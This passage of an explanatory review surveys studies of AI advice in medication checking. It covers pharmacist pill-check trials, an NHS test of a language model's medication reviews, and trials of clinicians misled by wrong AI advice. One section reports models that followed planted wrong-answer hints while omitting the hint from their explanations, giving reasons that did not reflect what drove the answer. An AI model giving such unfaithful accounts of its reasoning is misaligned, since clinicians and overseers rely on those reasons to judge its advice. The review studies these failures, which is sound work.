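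In the gaze data, pharmacists without AI looked last at the filled bottle before deciding in 66% of trials. With the chart, they looked last at the bottle in 24% of trials and at the chart in 51%. The layout may partly explain this, since the AI's advice was at the bottom right of the screen, but many pharmacists seem to have relied on the chart rather than the bottle for their final decision.

### Trust that fell when the AI was right

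After each decision, pharmacists saw whether they had been right, then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. Kim and colleagues found that pharmacists who had seen the chart trusted the AI more at the end of the session. The evidence is thin, since the result was significant only because the researchers tested for an increase and not for a decrease. Average trust over the whole session was 77 with the chart and 70 without it, which was not a significant difference.

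The chart had a clearer effect on how trust changed from one bottle to the next. When the AI approved the wrong pills, trust fell further among pharmacists who had seen the chart, which makes sense because the AI had been both confident and wrong. When the AI correctly rejected a bottle, trust rose among pharmacists who saw only the advice but fell among those who also saw the chart. They apparently trusted the AI less because it had shown doubt, even after learning that its advice was right. Yet the group with the chart made its best decisions on these bottles, getting 96% of them right. A hospital that judged such a display by users' trust could remove the chart even though it helped them.

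Other researchers have also found that showing uncertainty can raise trust overall. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Neither measure shows whether they caught more of the AI's mistakes.

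### Advice before or after the pharmacist's own judgement

The Michigan team next tested when the advice should appear. Pharmacists who see it first may defer to it more, as physicians did in the study described by Columbia University, while those who see it after forming their own judgment may be reluctant to change their minds.

*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment with 50 pharmacists. Each checked 100 bottles without AI, 100 with the ticks and crosses visible from the start, and 100 with an AI that showed nothing unless it disagreed with the pharmacist's decision. When it disagreed, a pop-up prompted the pharmacist to confirm or change the decision.

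The timing of the advice made little difference to trust. When the AI wrongly rejected a correctly filled bottle, trust fell by 16.0 points if the advice had been visible from the start and by 17.8 points if the AI waited for the pharmacist's decision. When the AI waited, trust fell by 18.1 points if a pop-up challenged a pharmacist who had been right, and by 10.8 points if the pharmacist had made the same mistake as the AI. This last comparison was not randomised, because the pharmacist's own decision determined whether a pop-up appeared.

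Judging by the paper's counts, about four in five pop-ups challenged a correct decision, because the pharmacists were better at the task than the AI, whose accuracy the researchers had lowered to 79%. If the AI had been right 98.5% of the time and pharmacists had made mistakes at the same rate as in the study, 10,000 bottles would have led to about 490 justified pop-ups and 140 unjustified ones. Pharmacists might feel quite differently about pop-ups that were usually justified.

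A pop-up that appears only when the pharmacist and the AI disagree also misses the mistakes they share. They made the same mistake on about 1% of the bottles in that condition, and the pharmacist could take the absence of a pop-up as reassurance.

The results on trust don't show which timing is safer. The trial also measured accuracy and reaction time, according to its entry in the trial directory Syfrah (2024), but the paper reports only trust. Kim and colleagues describe one experiment in which physicians made more accurate diagnoses when the advice came after their own judgement, but another in which veterinary radiologists did better when it came first. The radiologists rarely revised a diagnosis they had already made, so later advice had little chance to help them.

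### From a photograph to a patient's record

Eyecon, for example, already sells pill-checking software as a subscription for its pill counters. But even for this task, pharmacists in the trials met the AI's errors more often than they would in everyday work. The average American community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022. If 1.5% of the bottles were wrong, which is roughly the dispensing error rate that Lester and colleagues cite, an AI with 98.5% accuracy would approve a wrong one about once a month. The pharmacists in the trial saw two such mistakes in one block of 100 bottles. After weeks of good advice, pharmacists might check much less carefully.

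They also learned the right answer after every bottle, which helped them judge how reliable the chart was. One pharmacist was sceptical of the unfamiliar chart at first but came to trust it after seeing more examples. In prescription screening, however, a pharmacist may never find out whether a decision was right. For example, if a patient bleeds three months after starting a blood thinner, it may be unclear whether the dose was the cause.

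The chart is also better suited to photographs than to patient records. A blurred imprint is visible in the photograph, so the 50 runs may disagree about it. But if a model calculates a dose from an out-of-date kidney test, all 50 runs will use the same old figure and may agree almost perfectly, so the chart would show a solid green bar.

Another difference is how much effort it takes to act on a doubt. In the bottle check, the evidence is already on the screen and a second look takes a moment. The same was true in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026). Its participants, who were reading chest X-rays, looked back and forth between the AI's output and the image more often when the AI was wrong, especially if they could check its explanation against the image. A claim that a patient has never had a stomach bleed is harder to verify, because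 the pharmacist may have to search years of notes or call the prescriber, who may not answer.

In the trial, the chart led pharmacists to reject about 5 more of every 100 bottles that the AI had correctly approved. At a pharmacy that dispenses 1,215 prescriptions a week, that would be about 60 extra rejections. Resolving them would take about an hour if each required a minute with a reopened bottle, but ten hours if each required a ten-minute search or telephone call, and pharmacists would then probably start ignoring the chart.

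## What a language model's written reasons got wrong in NHS patient records

A language model can take over the work of searching years of records, which the bottle check never required. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on the records of 277 patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. An expert clinician then assessed the problems the model reported and the actions it proposed. The study shows what was wrong with the model's reasons, but not how busy clinicians would have responded to them.

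### 277 patients, one model and one reviewer

The researchers, several of whom worked in the British government's AI unit, had access to the records of about 2.1 million adults. They selected 300 patients, deliberately including many complicated cases. A third of the 300 had met a standard criterion for risky prescribing, such as taking a beta blocker despite having asthma, and another third were similar patients who had not. The team later dropped 23 because of poor data.

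The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone can download it, so the team could run it inside the secure system that held the records. The model received each patient's coded record in date order, with diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays. It had no drug reference and none of the free-text notes in which GPs explain what they decided and why. For each patient it produced a summary, a list of problems with evidence for each, and a plan of action.

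The clinician found 206 patients with a problem that needed action. The model flagged all 206, along with 12 of the 71 who had no such problem. On flagging alone, it was right for 95.7% of patients.

It did much worse on the details. For 121 of the 206 patients, it listed every problem the clinician accepted and no others. For 71 of those 121, its plan was also entirely right. With the 59 patients it correctly left alone, that makes 130 fully correct outputs, or 46.9% of the 277. Among patients who needed something done, the share was 34%.

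The model found at least one real problem in each of the 206 patients, and a partly correct output can still be useful. But in 57 cases its list mixed real problems with mistaken ones, so a reader would have to check each item separately. There would also be a lot to read, because the model flagged 46% of even those patients who met none of the criteria for risky prescribing.

Normand and colleagues traced 178 failures, in 148 patients, to five causes.

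| Cause | Failures | How a reader could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 51 | Ask the patient, or whoever started the drug |
| Protocol against patient | 49 | Find out the aims of the patient's care, and read the whole guideline |
| Protocol against practice | 30 | Know how the NHS prescribes and supplies medicines |
| Factual error | 25 | Look the claim up in a drug reference |
| Unsafe sequence of steps | 23 | Check how to stop or replace the drug safely |

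### Acting too soon and applying guidelines too rigidly

In 42 of the 51 cases of overconfidence, the model recommended an action before anyone had confirmed a fact that the recommendation depended on. One 32-year-old woman was taking the combined contraceptive pill, and her record showed a pregnancy five months earlier. The model recommended stopping the pill immediately. The entry was real, but she might no longer have been pregnant, and the way to find out was to ask her.

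A 76-year-old woman with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat was taking verapamil, which slows the heart but can make heart failure worse. The model recommended stopping it immediately. Its reason was medically correct but left out that she was taking the drug to control her heart rate. A reader would have to find out why she was taking verapamil and discuss a safer replacement with a specialist before stopping it.

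The model's instructions probably encouraged its overconfidence. They required specific actions, did not allow a referral to a specialist on its own, and gave "Stop verapamil immediately" as an example of a good answer. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that asking for decisive advice may have contributed to the problem. By contrast, *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes a prescription checker designed to flag missing patient information instead of giving a verdict without it.

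In the 49 "protocol against patient" cases, the model applied a general rule that didn't suit the person. An 80-year-old woman with heart disease, kidney disease and severe frailty had stopped aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. The model treated all four as omissions and recommended restarting them. The reviewer thought stopping them had been appropriate so near the end of her life. A reader would have to know what she and her doctors were trying to achieve to see this, and her coded record didn't include that.

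Other cases required checking the dosing rule. A 68-year-old man was taking the standard dose of apixaban, a blood thinner. His creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, was 135, and the model recommended a lower dose. The reading was high enough to count towards a dose reduction, but the rule also requires the patient to be at least 80 or to weigh no more than 60 kg. A pharmacist who checked the reading against the record would have found it correct and could still have been misled.

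### Two ramipril prescriptions that made one dose

A 56-year-old woman had two current prescriptions for ramipril, a blood pressure drug, one for 2.5 mg and one for 1.25 mg. The model flagged the prescriptions as duplicates that were giving her too much of the drug, and recommended stopping the 1.25 mg tablet. But she was meant to take both, for a total dose of 3.75 mg, because no single tablet contains that amount. Following the advice would have cut her dose by a third.

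The recommendation was based on accurate evidence, since she did have two prescriptions for the same drug, but the model wrongly treated them as an error. Its advice would have been right if her GP had raised the dose from 1.25 mg to 2.5 mg and forgotten to cancel the old prescription. To tell the two cases apart, a reader needs to know which strengths the drug comes in and what daily dose the GP intended. Any drug reference lists the strengths. The directions on the prescriptions may show the intended dose, or the reader may have to ask the GP or the patient.

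The model often misinterpreted multiple prescriptions for the same drug, although its instructions explained that doctors commonly combine prescriptions to reach a dose. For a woman taking perindopril as a 2 mg and a 4 mg tablet, it recommended a single 6 mg tablet, which doesn't exist. For a pregnant woman with two entries for the antidepressant venlafaxine, it added the doses up to 525 mg a day and recommended stopping both. One prescription had actually replaced the other, and her record noted that she wasn't taking them together.

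Eleven of the 30 failures in this group occurred because the model failed to account for other aspects of how the NHS works. In one case, it recommended urgently starting insulin for a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes because her GP record listed none. People with type 1 diabetes can't live without insulin, so she was almost certainly already getting it from a hospital clinic, whose prescriptions the GP record didn't show.

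### Wrong facts and unsafe steps

The factual errors are the easiest to catch if someone checks for them. Monomil XL is a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a drug for angina. In three patients' reviews, the model described it as containing clopidogrel (which prevents clots), as a calcium channel blocker and as an opioid. It also said a 49-year-old man's maximum dose of citalopram, an antidepressant, was 20 mg because he was over 45. His correct maximum was 40 mg. British guidance sets a 20 mg limit for people over 65, so the false statement would have sounded familiar to many readers.

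One remedy for factual errors is to give the model a reference text. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a Shanghai hospital by giving a small model the relevant parts of each drug's official package insert. The share of prescriptions for which the model made a false statement fell from 19.7% to 4.7%. The same proportional reduction in the NHS study would have removed about 19 of the 25 factual errors, leaving about 159 of the 178 failures.

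In the remaining 23 failures, the model proposed an unsafe way to reach the right goal. It recommended that a 76-year-old woman with memory problems stop amitriptyline, which can worsen confusion. The reviewer agreed that she should stop, but the model recommended stopping immediately, when the dose should be reduced over several weeks. For a 27-year-old woman whose weight made her contraceptive pill less reliable, it recommended stopping the pill and then discussing alternatives, which would have left her with no contraception in between.

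These errors are hard to spot from the explanation because it supports the goal, which is correct. The reader has to think through how the patient would carry out the plan, including whether the drug needs tapering and what will protect the patient in the meantime.

### How far to trust the reviewer's agreement

The clinician marked each case with the model's output on the screen. This can cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Normand and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by running the model ten times on each patient and measuring how often it repeated its original answer. It did so 96.4% of the time for patients it had first flagged, but only 62.9% of the time for patients it had not.

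Suppose the clinician had decided, before seeing any output, that 206 patients had a problem and 71 did not, and the model's first run had matched every verdict. A new run would flag about 199 of the 206 and not flag about 45 of the 71, matching the clinician on about 243 of the 277 patients (87.8%). The researchers treat this as a ceiling, because a model whose output varies this much between runs can't be expected to agree more closely with a fixed set of verdicts. The run on the clinician's screen matched 265 verdicts (95.7%), which is 7.9 percentage points, or about 22 patients, above the ceiling. This suggests that the clinician's verdicts shifted towards the output on the screen.

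If anything, the calculation understates the problem. It assumes that the model initially flagged none of the 71 patients without a problem, but it had flagged 12. Correcting this lowers the upper limit to about 85%.

Anchoring casts the most doubt on the finding that the model missed no patients who needed action. The clinician agreed with the model that none of the 59 unflagged patients did. But the model would have flagged about 22 of them on another run, and the clinician accepted 94.5% of the flags it did raise. If the clinician had seen a different run, some of those 22 might have been counted as having a problem.

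A second reviewer might also have disagreed with the first. In one case recorded as a failure, the model recommended a statin for a woman with heart disease. The reviewer objected that her ten-year risk score was 7.8%, below the 10% at which treatment starts. But that score is meant for people who don't yet have heart disease, so the model was probably right.

### Harm ratings and repeated runs

An experienced clinician also rated the harm each faulty recommendation would have caused if staff had followed it without checking. The clinician judged that 48.3% would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm, and 7.5% moderate harm, meaning extra treatment or lasting damage. Only the verapamil recommendation could have caused severe harm, and none was likely to cause death. About 14 failures were therefore rated as causing at least moderate harm, or one for every 20 patients reviewed, though these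 patients had more complicated cases than those on a typical GP's list. The researchers point out that medication reviews mostly concern long-term treatment, where a bad decision tends to do less damage than in an emergency.

The quality of the reviews also varied widely between runs on the same record. The team had a language model score each review from 0 to 1 against the clinician's marks. On average, a patient's best and worst scores over ten runs differed by 0.55, and only 27 of 190 patients had consistently similar scores. The scoring itself was much more stable, so most of the variation came from the reviews. If the software ran afresh each time, a pharmacist who opened the same record twice could read two quite different arguments.

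### Whether the written reason drove the advice

The NHS study tested whether the model's reasons were right for the patient, not whether they were faithful to what had produced the recommendation. If the two ramipril entries really did lead the model to recommend stopping one, its explanation was faithful even though it was wrong. In that case it was also useful, because it showed a pharmacist exactly which assumption to check. An explanation can also be medically sound but have had no influence on the recommendation.

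Nobody can tell whether an explanation caused the model's answer by reading it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of methods for grading medical explanations, notes that even a complete and correct explanation may not have caused the answer. To find out, researchers have to change the model's input and see whether its answer and explanation change too.

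The clearest medical evidence comes from *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models from 2025 on 100 medical exam questions: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Most of these were changes from the answers they had given without the hint, so the hint had clearly caused them. Yet ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude did so only about half the time. When they left it out, a reader would have seen only an argument from symptoms and test results.

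Patient records can contain hints, such as an old note that a dose is correct. A model might follow the note but justify the dose by the patient's kidney function, and its explanation would give no sign that it had relied on the note. The experiment didn't test this, and a blunt statement of the "correct answer" is more persuasive than most notes.

Another test is to delete something the explanation cites and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues found that removing one cited passage changed only about 10% of answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test with six models and 150 questions, and removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

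The other cited reasons may still have influenced the answers, despite these figures. One of the exam questions describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which together point to a rare inherited disease. Without the silver hair, the blood cells would still suggest the same diagnosis, even if the hair had influenced the original answer.

Bolla and colleagues also found that deletions changed wrong answers more often than right ones (39.8% against 21.2%). They see this as a sign that models can reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that models' answers are less stable on questions that are hard for them, so some of the wrong answers might have changed with nothing deleted. The study's finding on agreement is more useful in practice, because it shows that a second model's agreement doesn't confirm the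 first one's reasons. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited, though different wording may explain some of that gap.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, altered facts instead of deleting them. In one question they changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", and the model still explained how to prevent the acute form. In 72.9% of such edits, tested across 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, neither the explanation nor the answer reflected the change. Keeping the same answer was rarely a mistake, since two clinicians judged it still defensible in 98.5% of the edited questions they reviewed. The explanations were more worrying because they often didn't account for the changed fact. All 11 models were small, and larger ones may miss fewer such changes.

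All three experiments used exam questions, not prescriptions. For a single prescription, an unfaithful explanation may do little harm. If a patient with a stomach ulcer is taking ibuprofen, stopping it is sensible however the software reached that advice, and a pharmacist can confirm both the ulcer and the ibuprofen. Faithfulness matters more when a clinician uses the explanation to predict how the software will handle the next patient, or to judge whether it took a factor such as kidney function into account, because an explanation can mention kidney function even if it didn't affect the recommendation.

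### Newer models on prescription review

The NHS results are a poor guide to what the best models can do at the end of 2026. gpt-oss-120b did better than the other three models in the study, but the secure system couldn't run the largest models available at the time. The researchers lost access to the records in November 2025, so they couldn't repeat the test with later models. A stronger model should correctly identify what Monomil XL contains, and may well recognise a combined dose of ramipril. It would still need someone to supply the reason an 80-year-old had stopped her heart drugs if nobody had entered it in the coded record.

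Several other studies have tested language models on prescriptions, and their results depend heavily on the task. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models with 27 Chinese pharmacists on textbook questions. On questions with one correct option, the best model scored 94% and the most senior pharmacists 90%. When they had to name the error and propose a remedy in their own words, the best model scored 0.431 out of 1 and the most senior pharmacists 0.322. These low scores may be partly due to the marking, which gave no credit for an answer that put the error in the wrong category.

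*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,547 questions built from the records of 584 hospital patients. Sixteen models had to pick out the drugs, doses and routes that doctors had prescribed at a particular moment from a list that also contained five unsuitable options. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose exactly the right set 46.1% of the time. This standard is strict, since a single extra drug makes the whole answer wrong, and choosing a treatment differs from checking one. But the errors resemble those in the NHS study. Models overlooked facts in the record, or noticed them and failed to draw the right conclusion.

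*Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, April 2026) tested five chatbots on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition, containing 270 known problems. Kimi K2 found 70% of the problems. ChatGPT found 45%, but it was running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Excluding a category with only two cases, the chatbots were worst at noticing that a drug didn't fit the diagnosis, finding 41% of these problems on average. The main score ignored false alarms, so a chatbot that objected to everything would have scored well.

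The Shanghai study comes closest to everyday work. Liu and colleagues took a random sample of 213 outpatient prescriptions, and senior pharmacists decided which were unsuitable without seeing the AI's output, which avoided the anchoring in the NHS study. When given the package inserts, the model flagged all 62 unsuitable prescriptions and 15 of the 151 suitable ones. Most of the prescribing errors were drugs that didn't fit the recorded diagnosis, which Huang and colleagues' chatbots often missed. The inserts probably helped, since they list the conditions each drug is meant to treat.

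None of the 213 prescriptions contained a clinically significant drug interaction or a confirmed contraindication, so the study can't show whether the model would catch those. The prescriptions were also short, typically with two drugs and a diagnosis, whereas some patients in the NHS study were taking 15 or more medicines. The average score in that study, based on the clinician's marks, fell from 0.83 for patients on four or fewer medicines to 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

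## Pharmacists and physicians acting on language-model advice

The NHS study measured how often a model's advice was right, but the effect on patients also depends on what clinicians do with that advice. In some trials, clinicians found far more errors with a language model than without one, while in others, wrong advice from the model clearly made their decisions worse.

### Six pharmacists in Singapore

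In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave six hospital pharmacists invented cases from a set of 40 covering 16 specialties. The set contained 91 prescribing errors, adapted from errors and interventions recorded at the researchers' hospital. A typical case had a clinical note and 13 medication orders. Senior pharmacists and physicians judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm.

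Each pharmacist reviewed seven or eight cases alone and a different seven or eight with advice from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. They had 90 minutes for each set. To get credit for catching an error, they had to identify the drug and the problem and propose an acceptable remedy that would not put the patient at risk.

| Reviewer | Errors found | Serious-harm errors found | Share of reported problems that were real |
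|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 46% | about 44% | 52% |
| Model alone | 51% | 52% | 35% |
| Pharmacist with model | 61% | 66% | 57% |

The improvement from 46% to 61% could be due to chance, since the three arrangements did not differ significantly. Six people reviewing a few cases each is too small a sample to tell whether the improvement was real, and some of them may have had easier cases when they had the model.

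The pattern is still encouraging. If these rates applied to all 91 errors, pharmacists alone would have found about 42 and raised 39 false alarms. The model alone would have found 46 and raised about 86 false alarms. Pharmacists with the model would have found 56 and raised only about 42 false alarms. They seem to have rejected many of the model's mistaken objections while learning from its good ones, as people with calibrated trust would.

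Dosing was the exception, as pharmacists found 52% of the inappropriate doses when working alone but 43% with the model. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between regions and that the model was trained on general text, not the hospital's own guidelines. The published figures don't show what the model advised in these cases. The pharmacists may have followed wrong advice about a dose, or they may have read a long note about other problems and assumed the dose was fine because the note didn't mention it.

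### Outpatient prescriptions in Shanghai

Liu and colleagues also tested their small model, which worked from official package inserts, with pharmacists at their Shanghai hospital and found a much larger benefit. Two pharmacists reviewed the 213 prescriptions, and each prescription had one review with the model and one without.

Without the model, the pharmacists caught 34 of the 62 unsuitable prescriptions. With it, they caught 61, and the average review took 1.1 minutes instead of 2.3. They also objected to 5 of the 151 suitable prescriptions instead of 9, though this difference could be due to chance.

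The pharmacists improved on the model too. Liu and colleagues report that pharmacists made 207 correct decisions with the model and 176 without it. Accepting the model's answer every time would have produced 198 correct decisions, because it raised 15 false alarms. The assisted pharmacists missed only one unsuitable prescription, which the model had flagged, so the error was a case of under-reliance.

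But the model flagged every unsuitable prescription, so the pharmacists never faced the most dangerous situation, an unsuitable prescription that it had not flagged. Working twice as fast did no harm here. If the model had missed ten of the 62, a pharmacist who had learned to read quickly when it flagged nothing might have missed most of those ten too. The reviews were also retrospective, so no patient was waiting.

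### Red alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, provides evidence from everyday care. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of training and a supervised year. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends what the clinician types to the language model GPT-4o and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow is a warning the clinician may open or ignore, and red is a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The warnings include a short reason and a suggested action. In one example, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

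Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI Consult software. Physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the software. In the main study period, they found 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had it. Judging by the paper's other figures, about 50 in every 100 visits had a treatment error with AI Consult, compared with about 57 without it.

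Errors were that common partly because the category included missing advice and follow-up plans as well as wrong drugs. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only slightly more often than by chance, which makes the result less precise but would not by itself favour either group. More seriously, the raters saw only the written notes, so software that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

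The software did little at first. It ran invisibly for the comparison group, so the researchers could count the red alerts those clinicians would have seen. In the early weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so clinicians who saw the alerts were hardly more likely to fix the problem than clinicians who didn't. Treatment errors were only 4% lower in that first month, which could be chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians and showed each one how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, and the 13% reduction in errors came in this later period.

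Korom and colleagues acknowledge that an unresolved alert can mean the clinician never saw it, didn't read it, or read it and disagreed. The rate of unresolved alerts therefore measures agreement with the software, not quality of care. Among the clinicians who left the fewest alerts unresolved, that rate fell from about 20% to zero. Unless the software's advice is always right, a clinician who resolves every red alert will sometimes follow bad advice.

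Evidence from the same clinics suggests that under-reliance was still the bigger problem. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult with 9,691 patients. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 of them mostly or entirely sound. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. At least 150 of the 232 rejected alerts were sound by the panel's judgement, because only 82 of the 1,000 were not. The panel thought the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases.

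Patients did not clearly benefit from the software. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had it and 2.0% of the others, and the difference was not significant before or after adjustment for clinic and clinician. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of the failure rate. Physicians again rated the treatment plans better when clinicians had the software, but prescribing of antibiotics and antimalarials was about equally appropriate in both groups.

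The green ticks may be riskier than the red alerts, because a clinician who reads a tick as approval will often be mistaken. Korom and colleagues' raters found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the software's last rating of the treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues had warned about pharmacists reading the absence of an alert as approval.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

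*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial that would deliberately give clinicians wrong advice, which none of the studies above did. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

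Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional references, both or neither. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients.

Physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Those given flawed recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

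These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians given flawed advice were right in about 62% of the other three, nearly 30 points below the group given good advice. Most of them still reached the right diagnosis when the advice was wrong.

Their training did not prevent this loss. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Making the advice optional did not prevent the loss either. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

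Over-reliance explains only part of the gap, because the comparison group was getting help. Suppose physicians without any AI would have been right 75% of the time on the three altered cases. About 15 points of the gap would then come from the help the comparison group received, and about 13 from the harm done by the errors. The trial had no group without AI, so the true split is unknown.

### How written reasons can help and harm

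The Shanghai pharmacists and the Pakistani physicians may have been equally willing to follow a model's advice. Doing so mostly helped the pharmacists, because their model was right about 93% of the time. In the half of the Pakistani trial that used flawed advice, the model was wrong in 50% of cases.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested how written reasons affect this balance. They asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An image model classified 10 of each person's 12 photographs correctly. Some participants saw only the model's answer and a confidence figure. Others also read reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

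| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Written reasons as well | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Written reasons increased both the benefit of correct AI advice and the harm of wrong advice. They did better overall only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. On these figures, written reasons do better than bare advice if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, and worse if it is right less often. If a missed cancer counts as worse than a false alarm, that threshold also depends on which of the two mistakes the AI tends to make.

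The 153 primary care physicians in a second experiment seemed to resist wrong advice better. Orson Xu, who led the research, said in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner. But the physicians had a different and much harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without AI, the first disease they named was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change.

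Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with supposed AI advice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The advice was a single category with no argument attached, so people can rely on AI far too much even without a persuasive explanation.

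### From diagnosis to prescriptions

No published trial up to December 2026 appears to have given pharmacists deliberately wrong language-model advice about prescriptions. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a review of AI in pharmacy practice, found 265 papers that discussed potential risks to patients rather than harm that had occurred. The closest experiments with pharmacists are the Michigan pill checks, where the wrong advice came as ticks and crosses. The follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, but again tested physicians on diagnosis.

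Some of the loss in that first trial probably carries over. Many of the physicians made mistakes even with other references available and about 12 minutes per patient, while the pharmacists in Shanghai spent one or two minutes on each prescription. The medical students in the Australian prescribing experiment also followed false alarms that a drug reference would have corrected.

Prescription screening differs from diagnosis in ways that could lessen or worsen over-reliance. A pharmacist can look up many of the relevant facts, such as a maximum dose or an interaction, while a diagnosis may stay uncertain until further tests come back. If she wrongly rejects a prescription, she normally has to contact the prescriber, who can correct the mistake.

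A wrong "confirm" is more dangerous because it gives the pharmacist and prescriber no reason to call each other. The prescriber has already chosen the drug, so the model's agreement looks like a second opinion in favour of it. But if the model relied on a diagnosis the prescriber entered wrongly, both opinions rest on the same mistake, and the pharmacist may be the last person who could notice it.

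The size of the loss can't be applied directly to prescription screening, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group contained significant errors, and physicians diagnosing a patient have many more possible answers than a pharmacist deciding whether to confirm a prescription. A trial for prescription screening would need to include wrong confirmations as well as wrong rejections, and a group of pharmacists working without the model.

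### What prose changes for the reader

Written reasons remove some of the difficulties that the UK clinicians had with charts. The pharmacist who asked what it meant for age to have a 35% influence on a decision would have no trouble understanding "the dose is high for an 84-year-old". Written reasons can also include facts that a bar chart leaves out, such as that the last kidney test is eight months old.

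Language-model advice may introduce another difficulty, because it resembles the way clinicians write to each other. The Singapore researchers had their model write its advice under the four headings of a standard clinical note: subjective, objective, assessment and plan. A colleague who writes in such a note that she has considered the patient's kidney function has normally done so. The same sentence from a model is much weaker evidence of this, since models can give reasons that did not influence their advice.

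Ong and colleagues see an advantage in this resemblance, because a clinician could question a model in plain language and get an answer about the patient at hand. Their study did not test this, because the pharmacists received fixed advice with each case. A follow-up question could expose a bad assumption, but it could also elicit a convincing defence of it.

A written explanation can also support a wrong conclusion with accurate facts. In one of the skin photographs, the image model misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation for that classification included the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but unusual moles can have it too. Xu and colleagues found that the written explanations rarely included invented signs but often relied on ones that were ambiguous or only partly present.

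The same could happen to the invented 72-year-old on a blood thinner. A model might write, "Kidney clearance is 58, which is above the limit of 50, so the standard dose is appropriate." A pharmacist who checks both figures will find them correct, and may then trust the conclusion more than if she had checked nothing, even though the kidney test is out of date. A bar chart also leaves out the test date, but the word "so" makes the conclusion look as if someone had already worked it out.

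### Visible reasoning and deference

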